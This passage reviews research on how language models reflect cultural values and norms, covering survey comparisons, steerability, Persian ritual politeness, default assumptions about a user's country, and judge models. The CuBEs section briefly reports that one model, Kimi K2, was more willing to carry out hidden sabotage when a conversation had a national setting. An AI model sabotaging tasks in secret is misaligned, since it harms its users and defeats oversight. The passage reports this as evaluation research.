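The researchers made the language of the prompt the only clue to the country, because users seldom mention theirs. They asked the model to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic and to write what they said, rather than to give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers ranked the topics by how much support they received and calculated how well this ranking matched the one from the real surveys. The highest correlations were only about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model and the country ranked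 every topic in the same order.

Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills were closer to the local population's values in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models this held only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models were further from the local population's values. Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether each model was closer to American values than to those of the countries where people speak the language.

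| Language of the prompt | Models closer to American than to local values |
|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 |

A general American bias would not explain the Portuguese result. The amount of training text does not explain it either, since Danish showed less of the bias than Dutch, which has more speakers.

Repeated samples of real respondents correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country, and the models' correlations with respondents were lower in every language. The best predictor of a close match was how consistently a model answered when the researchers repeated a topic with different wording. Part of this link is arithmetic, because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything else. Some of the apparent progress from one model to the next may therefore be a reduction in noise.

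### Sixty-six countries and three periods

Liu and colleagues compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with those of people in 66 countries and territories on 144 World Values Survey questions. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity score, 0.86. The researchers reported scores for individual countries mainly for DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed. It scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. China was among the six countries it matched worst, so a model's answers don't necessarily resemble those of people in its developer's home country.

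The researchers then compared the model with a simple baseline, the average answers of people in all the countries. For most countries, and especially for developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, this average was closer to the country's own answers than DeepSeek-R1 was. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better.

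Liu and colleagues also disagree with Durmus and colleagues about language. They translated their prompts into eight languages and found that using a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across the models rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used newer models and the survey's official translations, whereas Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions. Liu and colleagues also included five examples of answer percentages in their prompts and asked the models to write percentages instead of choosing an option.

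Liu and colleagues tested which period the models reflected, using 75 questions that the survey had asked in 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent answers best. For each model, the test included only countries whose answers the model already matched about as well as the worldwide average did, so it cannot show whether a model's picture of Egypt, for example, is out of date.

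### Simulated countries near the average

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found that models' answers also stay near the middle when the models are told to answer as someone from a particular country. The researchers told ten models, five American and five Chinese, to act as an average person from each of 20 countries, and asked them Hofstede's 24 questions in each of 20 languages. The simulated countries' scores clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the real countries' scores were much further apart. Models similarly underestimate the differences between societies in everyday norms, putting them at less than half their real size.

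Clustering makes a simple distance between real and model scores misleading. The models' scores were closest to India's, but India's real scores are near the global average, so a model that ignored the instruction to imitate India would also have come close. To account for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided the distance between a country's real scores and the global average by the distance between its real scores and the model's. If a country is 20 points from the average and a model misses its scores by 10, the ratio is 2. If a country is 5 points from the average and the model misses by 5, the ratio is only 1, although the miss is smaller.

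Provided both distances are averaged over the dimensions in the same way, a model that gave the global average for every country would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was higher than that for only five of the 20 countries: the United States at 1.99, Germany at 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain at 1.02 or 1.03. China had 0.87, and Bangladesh had the lowest ratio, 0.59. For the other 15 countries, the global average was a better guess than the models' answers. The Chinese models also matched the United States better than they matched China.

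Hofstede's country scores are a shaky standard for judging the models, since Gerlach and Eriksson's newer survey did not confirm the scores for power distance and individualism. A model could fail to reproduce the published score for Bangladesh and still answer much as Bangladeshis do today. This objection applies less to the clustering, which concerns how little the models' answers changed between countries.

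### Three assumptions about cultural alignment

Statements such as "this model is closest to Canada" assume that the model has something like a cultural position that a survey can measure. Khan and colleagues divided this into three assumptions. Stability means that a model's cultural leaning stays much the same when the evaluation changes but the meaning of the questions doesn't. Extrapolability means that if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will probably agree with it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture do.

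They tested five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

#### Stability

For the first test, the researchers took 180 questions with four-point answer scales from the collection that Durmus and colleagues had built, along with the answers of people in 15 countries. They varied only the order of the options, which ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option.

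With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Reversing the options or changing the form of the reply often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Listing the options in the other order could therefore have made the same model resemble a different country.

People also react to the order of options, and a stricter comparison would have measured how far these changes move human averages. But which country a model resembles depends on how large the shift in its answers is compared with real differences between countries.

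Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models might show without being asked about their values. GPT-4o used a set of 813 cover letters for technology jobs to write pairs of versions that differed in cultural tone, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The five models then rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, while the researchers changed the rating task in four ways. The table shows how much these changes shifted the average rating for three dimensions. An asterisk marks shifts that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

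| Change in the task | Individualism | Power distance | Long-term orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the letters together or separately | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Using a scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.07* |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.29* | 0.11 | 0.37* |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.77* |

Long-term orientation, a preference for future rewards over tradition and quick results, was the least stable of the three, while the ratings for power distance hardly changed. Khan and colleagues expected the three roles to produce the same judgement of a letter. This expectation is debatable, because a hiring manager and an applicant have different interests, and a person might also rate the letters differently in each role.

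#### Extrapolability

To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries, with 13 countries for each model. They used a clustering program to group similar countries based on all six dimensions, then repeated the grouping with every smaller selection of dimensions and measured how well the groups agreed.

Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched those based on all six barely better than random groups would. With most of the dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups. Some rise was inevitable, since five dimensions contain most of the data in all six.

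The real countries' scores behaved in much the same way. A survey about power distance alone would be a poor basis for predicting how Mexicans, Japanese people or a model would answer questions about individualism. The result is therefore a reason for caution about narrow surveys in general, and provides little evidence about models in particular.

#### Steerability

In the steerability test, the researchers told each model to respond as someone from one of the 15 countries, then compared its answers with those of people from that country. They used two prompts, one adapted from earlier work by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues and one that a program had optimised using half of the questions and the human answers to them.

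With the first prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even the lowest ratio for any single model was 5.66 with the first prompt and 1.38 with the optimised one. The answers of people in another of the countries would therefore have been a better guide to how Nigerians answered, for example, than those of a model asked to respond as a Nigerian.

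Part of the gap may exist because a country's figure summarises many people's answers, while a model at the settings used gives one answer to each question. Suppose that national averages typically differ by 0.15 and that one person's answer typically lies 0.3 from their country's average. A randomly chosen Nigerian would then typically be twice as far from Nigeria's average as other countries' averages are. This could explain a ratio near 2, but not one above 6. The large improvement from the optimised prompt shows that much of the original failure came from the prompt.

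### The value of human lives

Khan and colleagues ended by showing how much one design choice can matter. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, with American lives well below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika's team had forced the model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another.

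Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale without a middle option, they also found that the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

The researchers conclude that the ranking came largely from the forced choice and that treating such answers as a deeply held bias is risky. Their result is also compatible with a model that has learned to pick the neutral answer to sensitive questions whenever it can. If so, the ranking could still matter in an application that requires the model to choose, such as one that prioritizes requests for aid. The ranking appears under one format and disappears under the other, but the experiment doesn't establish which format is closer to how the model would act in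 such an application.

Khan and colleagues ran a limited set of experiments, a weakness they criticise in others. They say that stability, extrapolability and steerability do not hold in general but may hold in particular circumstances. They also caution that their work does not show that measuring cultural alignment is fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, and have others try to overturn the results.

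Liu and colleagues tested their results by shuffling the answer options, reducing the number of examples in the prompt and changing the percentages in those examples. For each model, the countries' scores before and after a change correlated at 0.966 or higher. This is compatible with the previous finding. Individual answers may shift a good deal when the format changes, but an average over 144 questions can still preserve the ranking of countries by how closely they match the model.

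### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Khan and colleagues' full set of tests on newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad come closest. They repeated Tao and colleagues' study with 12 models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most recent, and measured how precisely the ten questions place a model on the cultural map. They asked each question with ten different random seeds, which show how much an answer varies by chance, and with 30 wordings of the instructions. The wordings were neutral, friendly or combative in tone. For each model and question, they calculated

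noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose that a model's answers to the question about abortion, on a ten-point scale, vary by 0.3 across seeds and 0.9 across wordings, while the average answers of the 12 models vary by 1.0. The ratio is 1.2, so the differences between models are smaller than the noise in this one.

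The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. Larger models were not reliably better: GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

This result is limited because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries do. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even if the survey had found a clear difference between the models and, for example, Jordan. The ratio therefore shows when researchers can't rank models against each other. Another limitation is that most of the 12 models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

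Despite this noise, with neutral instructions, ten of the twelve models still fell in the self-expression half of the map, including four trained by Chinese developers. The other two refused too many questions for the researchers to place them. GPT-4o landed at (3.66, 0.18), close to Tao and colleagues' average for the GPT models, (3.35, 0.50). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearer the centre, at (1.28, 0.39). The evidence is good enough to show that these models lean towards self-expression values, but not which country they most resemble.

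In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether mentioning a country brings a model's answers closer to that country's. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions across 13 combinations of language and country, and measured the gap between each model's answers and the country's on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as a person from the country reduced the gap from 0.34 to 0.31, while asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced it to 0.27. For Claude, the two wordings worked about equally well, and neither closed more than about 6% of the gap.

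These newer models can therefore be steered to a degree, but most of the gap remains, and its size depends on a detail of the request. The prompts helped most with religion and gender roles, and least with trust in institutions and questions about democracy. Models were similarly uneven on everyday norms, predicting national differences over kissing far better than differences over talking.

### Measuring disagreement within a country

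A model can match a country's average answers and still misrepresent the views of its people. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 datasets for testing models' cultural alignment and classified 97.1% as covering only a culture's majority or typical view. Measures that compare whole distributions of answers, like those of Durmus and Liu, capture disagreement on each question but not whether the same people disagree from one question to the next.

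Suppose half of a country's people approve of divorce and the same half approve of abortion. A model whose simulated respondents approve of each at random would match both percentages but not the correlation between the two opinions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) examined models adapted to particular demographic groups and found that they did not reproduce the correlations between answers in the human data. Researchers derive dimensions such as Hofstede's and Schwartz's from such correlations. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, by contrast, the models' answers about cultural identity and national pride were more strongly correlated than people's.

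Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to measure how far a group shares a common set of answers. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced it in 1986 for cases in which a researcher does not know the "right" answers in a culture and has to infer them from the respondents. It assumes that people who know a shared culture well will tend to agree with one another.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies a version of the theory to models. The method starts with the correlation between every two respondents' answers. From these correlations, it calculates a competence score for each respondent. The score is high for those who agree with respondents whom others also agree with. The method then averages the answers to each question, giving more weight to respondents with higher scores. It also measures how much of the agreement a single shared pattern explains.

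Suppose that five people answer a survey. Four of them correlate with each other at 0.5, and the fifth correlates with each of them at only 0.1. A single shared pattern explains about 51% of the variation. The fifth person's competence, meaning how closely their answers match that pattern, is about 0.26 if the others' is 1. If the four choose 4 on some question and the fifth chooses 1, the consensus weighted by competence is (4 × 4 + 0.26 × 1)/4.26 = 3.8, which rounds to 4. A simple average would be 3.4, which rounds to 3, an answer that nobody chose. A person with low competence in this sense may know the culture well but disagree with the majority.

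Pothugunta and Lalor used World Values Survey answers on 12 topics from ten countries. Five of the countries, including Japan and Germany, had little ethnic diversity, and the other five, including Malaysia and the United States, had more. Ten models answered the questions for each country using six different prompts, giving 60 simulated respondents per country. The researchers worked out a consensus for the people and another for the models, then measured how often the two matched and how strongly each group agreed internally. In the table, a positive difference means that the models agreed among themselves more than the people did.

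| Subject | Same answer, less diverse countries | Same answer, more diverse countries | Difference in agreement, less diverse | Difference in agreement, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the people's consensus answer, but their answers were more uniform than the people's. By an ordinary comparison of averages, this would be a success. On science and technology, the models' answers were also more uniform, but they mostly centered on a different answer. On happiness, at least in the less diverse countries, the models' answers differed from the people's and showed little consensus.

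The difference between the first two cases and a faithful copy affects the advice a model gives. In the previous section's invented country P, a model that exaggerated the consensus would recommend the blunt draft, as the majority would, but would not warn the engineer that one colleague in four might take offence.

The 60 simulated respondents came from ten different models, so their agreement partly reflects how similar several companies' models are. It does not show how much one model's answers would vary if 60 people in Lima each asked it the same question. The method is also designed to find a single shared pattern. In a country with two opposed groups, it can show that consensus is weak, but researchers need further analysis to find out who belongs to each group and what they believe.

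## How do language models handle differing norms in conversation?

Surveys record which option a model picks when asked for its views, but people who use an assistant see how it drafts an email or gives advice about a family quarrel. In humans, stated values and behavior often differ. For example, someone may sincerely say that she values honesty and still tell a friend that an overcooked dinner was delicious.

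### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether the values a model states predict the actions it chooses. In each of 132 settings, which paired 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and religion, a model rated its agreement with the 56 values from Schwartz's longer questionnaire. For each value, it also chose separately between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task. A language model wrote the actions, and 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90.

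When the setting was work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" as a value but chose an action that began "I make decisions for my team" and included delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. When the setting was religion in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public.

The seven models contradicted themselves in 14% to 19% of cases, which sounds modest. The researchers' main measure, the F1 score, gives a worse picture, with results from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The two measures differ because models endorse most values, so their two sets of answers would often match even if they were unrelated. The F1 score ignores the values that a model endorses in both tasks:

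F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

F1 is 2b/(2b + m), where b is the number of values the model rejects both times and m is the number of mismatches. Suppose a model rejects 15 of 100 values when asked and goes against 15 in its actions, but only 8 values are in both groups. Its answers match its actions on 86 values, yet F1 is only 16/(16 + 14) = 0.53. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. In this test, a model's statements were therefore a fair guide to its choices when it claimed to hold a value, but a poor guide when it claimed to reject one.

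Models also differed in how their actions contradicted their stated values. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it 1,385 times, but endorsed a value and then chose against it only 36 times. Claude Sonnet 4 made the first error 203 times and the second 903 times. Stated values and actions often matched better in Western settings. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

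These results are weaker evidence about conduct than the word "action" suggests, because the models picked one of two sentences, which resembles answering a second questionnaire. The sentences could also be poor tests of a value, since a manager who dislikes dominating people still has to make decisions and set deadlines. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may oversimplify. Companies have since replaced all seven models.

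### A country, a value or a rule

Developers who use context labels need to know how much information a label must contain. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests this by giving models the same story with different amounts of cultural information. Its 2,633 short stories cover etiquette in 75 countries, and each ends with the question of whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable. The answer is yes, no or neutral, where neutral means that the norm doesn't apply. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from norms in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with members of each community.

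In one story, Michael eats at a friend's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story is set in Egypt, though its text doesn't name the country, and guests there should leave a little food, according to the Cultural Atlas. The researchers tested every model on each story with three levels of information: the country alone, the country with a general value, and an explicit rule.

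| Information given with the story | Example | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and value | Egypt; appreciation for the host's effort | Below 60% | Above 90% |
| Explicit rule | Leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation | Below 82% | 95.6% |

The value does little to settle Michael's case, because he emptied his plate to show appreciation. To answer correctly, a model has to know how Egyptian guests show appreciation. As with the Greeks and the Callatiae, a shared value does not determine the custom.

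A model given the explicit rule needs no knowledge of Egypt. It only has to determine whether the story follows the rule, breaks it or is unrelated to it. The best model still got almost one story in five wrong. Models did better on stories in which the character behaved acceptably, and Rao and colleagues suspect this reflects a tendency to agree. A developer could therefore store the right norm for the engineer's office and still get a bad draft if the model misapplied it.

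The human scores come from small groups. Two graduate students answered 480 questions when given the rule, and three answered questions about India, China and South Korea when given the country and value. Crowdworkers who checked 300 stories approved the links between story, rule, value and answer 84% of the time on average, so some of the models' errors may be faults in the test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well apply a stated rule more reliably.

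*The Culture Within* (2026) tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen against records of behaviour in 75 countries and measured how much it helped to give the models a general value as well as a country's name. Adding the value of avoiding friction with others improved results by only 2 to 6 percentage points, since the models already recommend similar politeness. Adding dominance, dependability or tradition improved them by 11 to 23 points. General values therefore helped most where local behaviour differed most from the models' usual advice.

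The same study compared the models' multiple-choice answers with their free-form answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better the answers matched documented behaviour in five English-speaking countries than in the other 70 when the prompt contained no cultural information.

| Model | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma | 26.3 | −1.4 |
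| Qwen | 23.6 | 11.2 |

Gemma showed no bias towards English-speaking countries when tested by multiple choice, but the largest bias of the three models in its own writing. Models often recognised the local behaviour in a list but did not produce it themselves, so tests that offer options, as *NormAd* does, probably make models look more adaptable than users find them.

### Persian ritual politeness

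In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond in situations that involve *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness. People practising *taarof* offer things they may not expect others to accept, and refuse things they may want. In the paper's opening example, an Iranian taxi driver ends a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as ritual and insist on paying.

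The test consists of 450 role-play scenes, each with an expected response, drawn from academic and cultural sources and reviewed by five native speakers. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. Two scenes that could both be labeled "offer of a drink at work in Iran" have opposite right answers. In one, a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour himself coffee and asks an employee whether he wants some, and the employee should decline at first. In the other, an employee brings a traditional drink from his own culture to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, who should accept because declining could seem disrespectful.

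The researchers gave five models the scenes in English and had GPT-4 compare each reply with the expected response. They also gave 30 scenes to each of 33 people, in three groups of 11.

| Respondents | Correct when taarof is appropriate | Correct when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
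| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. A respondent who always answered plainly would score well in the last column without knowing anything about taarof, so the models' high scores there don't show that they could tell the two kinds of scene apart.

All five models improved when the researchers translated the scenes into Persian. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25. The two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and a version of it with extra training on Persian text, gained 11 to 13. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenes made almost no difference to the three larger models. Persian brought out knowledge that they already had, so an Iranian who writes to the assistant in English would lose most of that benefit.

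The models did best with gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing a gift at first, which would make the pattern common in the models' training data. They did worst with compliments and requests, which often need the kind of indirectness that the engineer might want in a message to her manager.

A reply can be polite by ordinary standards and still violate taarof, the Persian practice of ritual politeness. A politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% of its replies met Persian expectations in scenes that called for taarof. The failures were typically courteous replies, such as graciously accepting an offer the first time it was made.

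Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that such a test covers only a narrow part of a culture. This criticism is fair if people treat the score as a measure of how well a model understands Iran. But narrowness is useful for testing a particular norm, because native speakers largely agree on the right reply. The test scores only one reply, so it simplifies a ritual that can run through several rounds of offers and refusals. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

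### When nobody names a country

Most of these tests name a country somewhere in the prompt. Branco and colleagues point out that people talking to a chatbot don't begin their questions with "in Spain" or "in the US". The model then has to assume a setting, and this unstated assumption takes the place of the country name.

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests which countries language models choose when a question about culture doesn't specify a place. The researchers wrote 1,320 such questions, including which values shape family life, and required the models to choose a place and answer briefly. They translated the questions into 24 languages, put them to eight models, and used another model to identify the countries in each answer.

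The language of the question had the largest effect. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the references were to countries where that language is official. Among the remaining references, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States, and one named both equally. The paper's title slightly overstates the preference for Japan. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned Japan 2,701 times, more than any other model did, but it mentioned countries where the language of the question is official 20,775 times.

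In 10,560 answers to the English questions, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times, nearly as often as all the countries where English is an official language combined. In Hausa, they mentioned it only 30 times. The models tended to mention a narrower range of countries in languages with less text on the web.

A model that picks Japan as an example has not necessarily adopted Japanese norms. Telling a model to choose a place encourages an interesting choice, and a person asked about traditional dances might also pick one from Japan. In surveys, models' answers lean towards the self-expression values typical of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. The study therefore shows which countries models use as examples, but it is weaker evidence of whose norms they would follow when giving advice.

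The language effect matters more in practice. A woman in Indonesia might ask an assistant how to settle a quarrel with her brother over their parents' house, without mentioning Indonesia because to her it is obvious. If she writes in Indonesian, the assistant may well assume an Indonesian family, since 76% of the references in answers to Indonesian questions were to countries where the language is official. If she writes in English, it has far fewer clues about her background. It might advise her to tell her brother frankly what she wants and to see a lawyer if he refuses. If her relatives expect an uncle to hear about the matter first, following this advice could draw the whole family into the quarrel.

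A chatbot could get a person's legal position wrong by inferring their country from the language they write in. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) gave seven models 60 prompts about matters that depend on a country's institutions, without naming the country. Prompts in Chinese tended to produce answers based on China's institutions. Prompts in English produced answers based on American institutions, on comparisons between countries or on no particular country. Pressing the models to commit to an answer changed the form of their replies but not the link between language and institutions. Japanese is a reasonable clue to a person's country, but English is a poor one because people in Singapore, Nigeria and India use it at work every day.

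The default affects style as well as content. According to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), models write American English unless told otherwise, and asking for British English reduces the American usage but does not consistently remove it. Such defaults can also influence people's own writing. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had people in India and the United States write with and without a language model's suggestions, and found that the suggestions pulled the Indian participants towards American style. An Indian engineer who accepted such suggestions might send her manager a message that neither of them would consider normal for their office.

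### Before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the preference for a few countries appears. They compared pre-trained models with the finished versions, using only the English questions. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the mentions were spread across countries. This measure is 0 if every mention goes to one country and 1 if all the countries get equal shares. For example, if a model named only four countries, one with 70% of the mentions and the others with 10% each, the entropy would be 0.68.

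Entropy fell after post-training in seven of eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. It dropped from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral 7B and rose only in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the post-trained models mentioned more countries than before but concentrated more heavily on the United States and Japan.

For the OLMo models, the researchers could also test an intermediate version, after supervised fine-tuning but before the later steps of post-training.

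| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate sample answers. The imbalance therefore has sources other than web text, and a few companies' choice of sample answers may matter a good deal. Developers can change these answers much more easily than the contents of the web.

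The comparison is imperfect because a model that has only been through pre-training continues text instead of answering questions, so the researchers reworded the questions as sentences to complete. Further training also changes how models answer in general, and a habit of giving a confident, typical example would lower the entropy even without a cultural preference. The result comes only from English and from models that are now at least one generation old.

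### The morals of stories

Models also narrow the range of answers when the country is known. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of a story. A reader of the fable in which a hard-working ant refuses to feed a grasshopper might conclude that hard work pays off, or that those who have plenty should share.

The researchers took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated each summary into 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people from a matching country each wrote a moral, 588 in all. Seven models then wrote morals for the same texts, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from that country. To compare two morals, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were.

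The morals GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for stories were closer to a person's moral than the morals of two people from the same country were to each other. But nearly all the models repeated themselves from one language to the next much more than people did. For one story, "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o's Hungarian and Japanese morals were both about love and self-sacrifice, while one human reader wrote in German that fate takes strange paths and another wrote in Dutch that it always finds you.

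The models mainly left out variety between individuals, since the human data show little difference between cultures. Morals by two people with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Morals by two people with the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With three readers for each text, the study could easily have missed subtle differences between cultures.

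Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output and might have come from a chatbot. Discarding them would make people seem more different from models than they are, but the main results held with those morals included.

Readers from the same 14 backgrounds then made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. They slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human moral. The models' morals may appeal because they state a familiar principle clearly. When GPT-4o labelled the morals with Schwartz's ten values, it found none of the ten in 36% of the human morals but in only 3% of the models' morals. Gemini applied the labels more freely, but its labels showed the same contrast. Models overused common values such as security and benevolence, and underused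 rarer ones such as power and pleasure.

Readers' preference for a clear and familiar moral creates a difficulty for developers who train models on human choices. A reader who compares two answers can't see that everyone else is getting much the same answer. Each choice of that moral is reasonable, but together such choices would reward a model for giving it to everyone. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have successors, but the way readers judge single answers doesn't depend on the model.

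### Conduct over a whole conversation

Tests of single replies miss how a model responds when a user argues, insists or reveals more. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) simulated conversations of several turns, set in 12 countries. One model wrote each situation, and a second played the user and scored how strongly the tested model showed a risky behaviour, from 1 to 10. The six behaviours include political bias, implicit stereotyping and reinforcing a user's delusions. They tested 13 models and compared conversations set in a named country with ones that had no cultural setting.

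| Model and behaviour | No cultural setting | Average of 12 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o, stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 |
| Kimi K2, sabotage on instruction | 4.67 | 8.31 |
| GPT-5.4, political bias | 3.89 | 3.91 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared heavily biased when tested without a cultural setting, but showed almost no bias in the Egyptian setting, where it scored 1.2. However, the situations changed along with the setting. When no country was specified, the political conversations were about the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while elsewhere they turned to religion or the legacy of colonial rule. The model may have treated people differently, or it may be more opinionated about American disputes than Egyptian ones.

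Chance may also explain many of the smaller differences, because each score without a setting averages only nine conversations. The researchers calculated a probable range for the true difference in each of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, and only 14 of those ranges excluded zero. The evidence that setting matters is strongest for political bias, where five models scored clearly higher without a country than with one.

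Kimi K2 was more willing to carry out hidden sabotage when the conversation had a national setting, although sabotage doesn't obviously depend on culture. Safety tests that leave out the setting could miss such a change. The study was entirely in English, and the newest models it included were GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3. It did not cover politeness, so it can't show how these models would handle the taxi driver or the engineer's manager.

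### Models as judges

Several of these studies use a language model to grade the answers because paying people to read tens of thousands of replies in many languages would be too expensive. If the grading model misses a cultural error, that error won't be counted in the study's results.

Ayad and colleagues checked their judge against 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, who each labelled 31 short exchanges. In one exchange, from the Philippines, a user attributes some symptoms to *usog*, a folk explanation of illness. The AI model names medical causes first, but also helps the user keep a log of visits alongside the symptoms. Annotators had to decide whether this help reinforced the belief, and those in every country were lenient. They differed on stereotypes. Most annotators from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria counted an exchange as stereotyping where those elsewhere counted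 it only partly or not at all. Only one of the 11 questions about stereotypes received the same majority answer in every country.

Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose as their judge, matched the majority answer of a country's annotators 68% of the time. The models they tried as judges tended to give the most common answer across all countries, and their answers varied less between countries than people's did. Such a judge would probably give a joke the same score in Lagos and Paris.

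The human answers are an unreliable standard, though. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the five annotators from each country averaged 0.28, with 0.54 in Nigeria and only 0.10 in France. Replacing one or two French annotators could therefore have changed the French majority answer, so part of what looks like disagreement between countries must be disagreement between individuals. The judges also did best where the annotators agreed, which suggests that some of the judges' apparent errors come from questions without a settled local answer.

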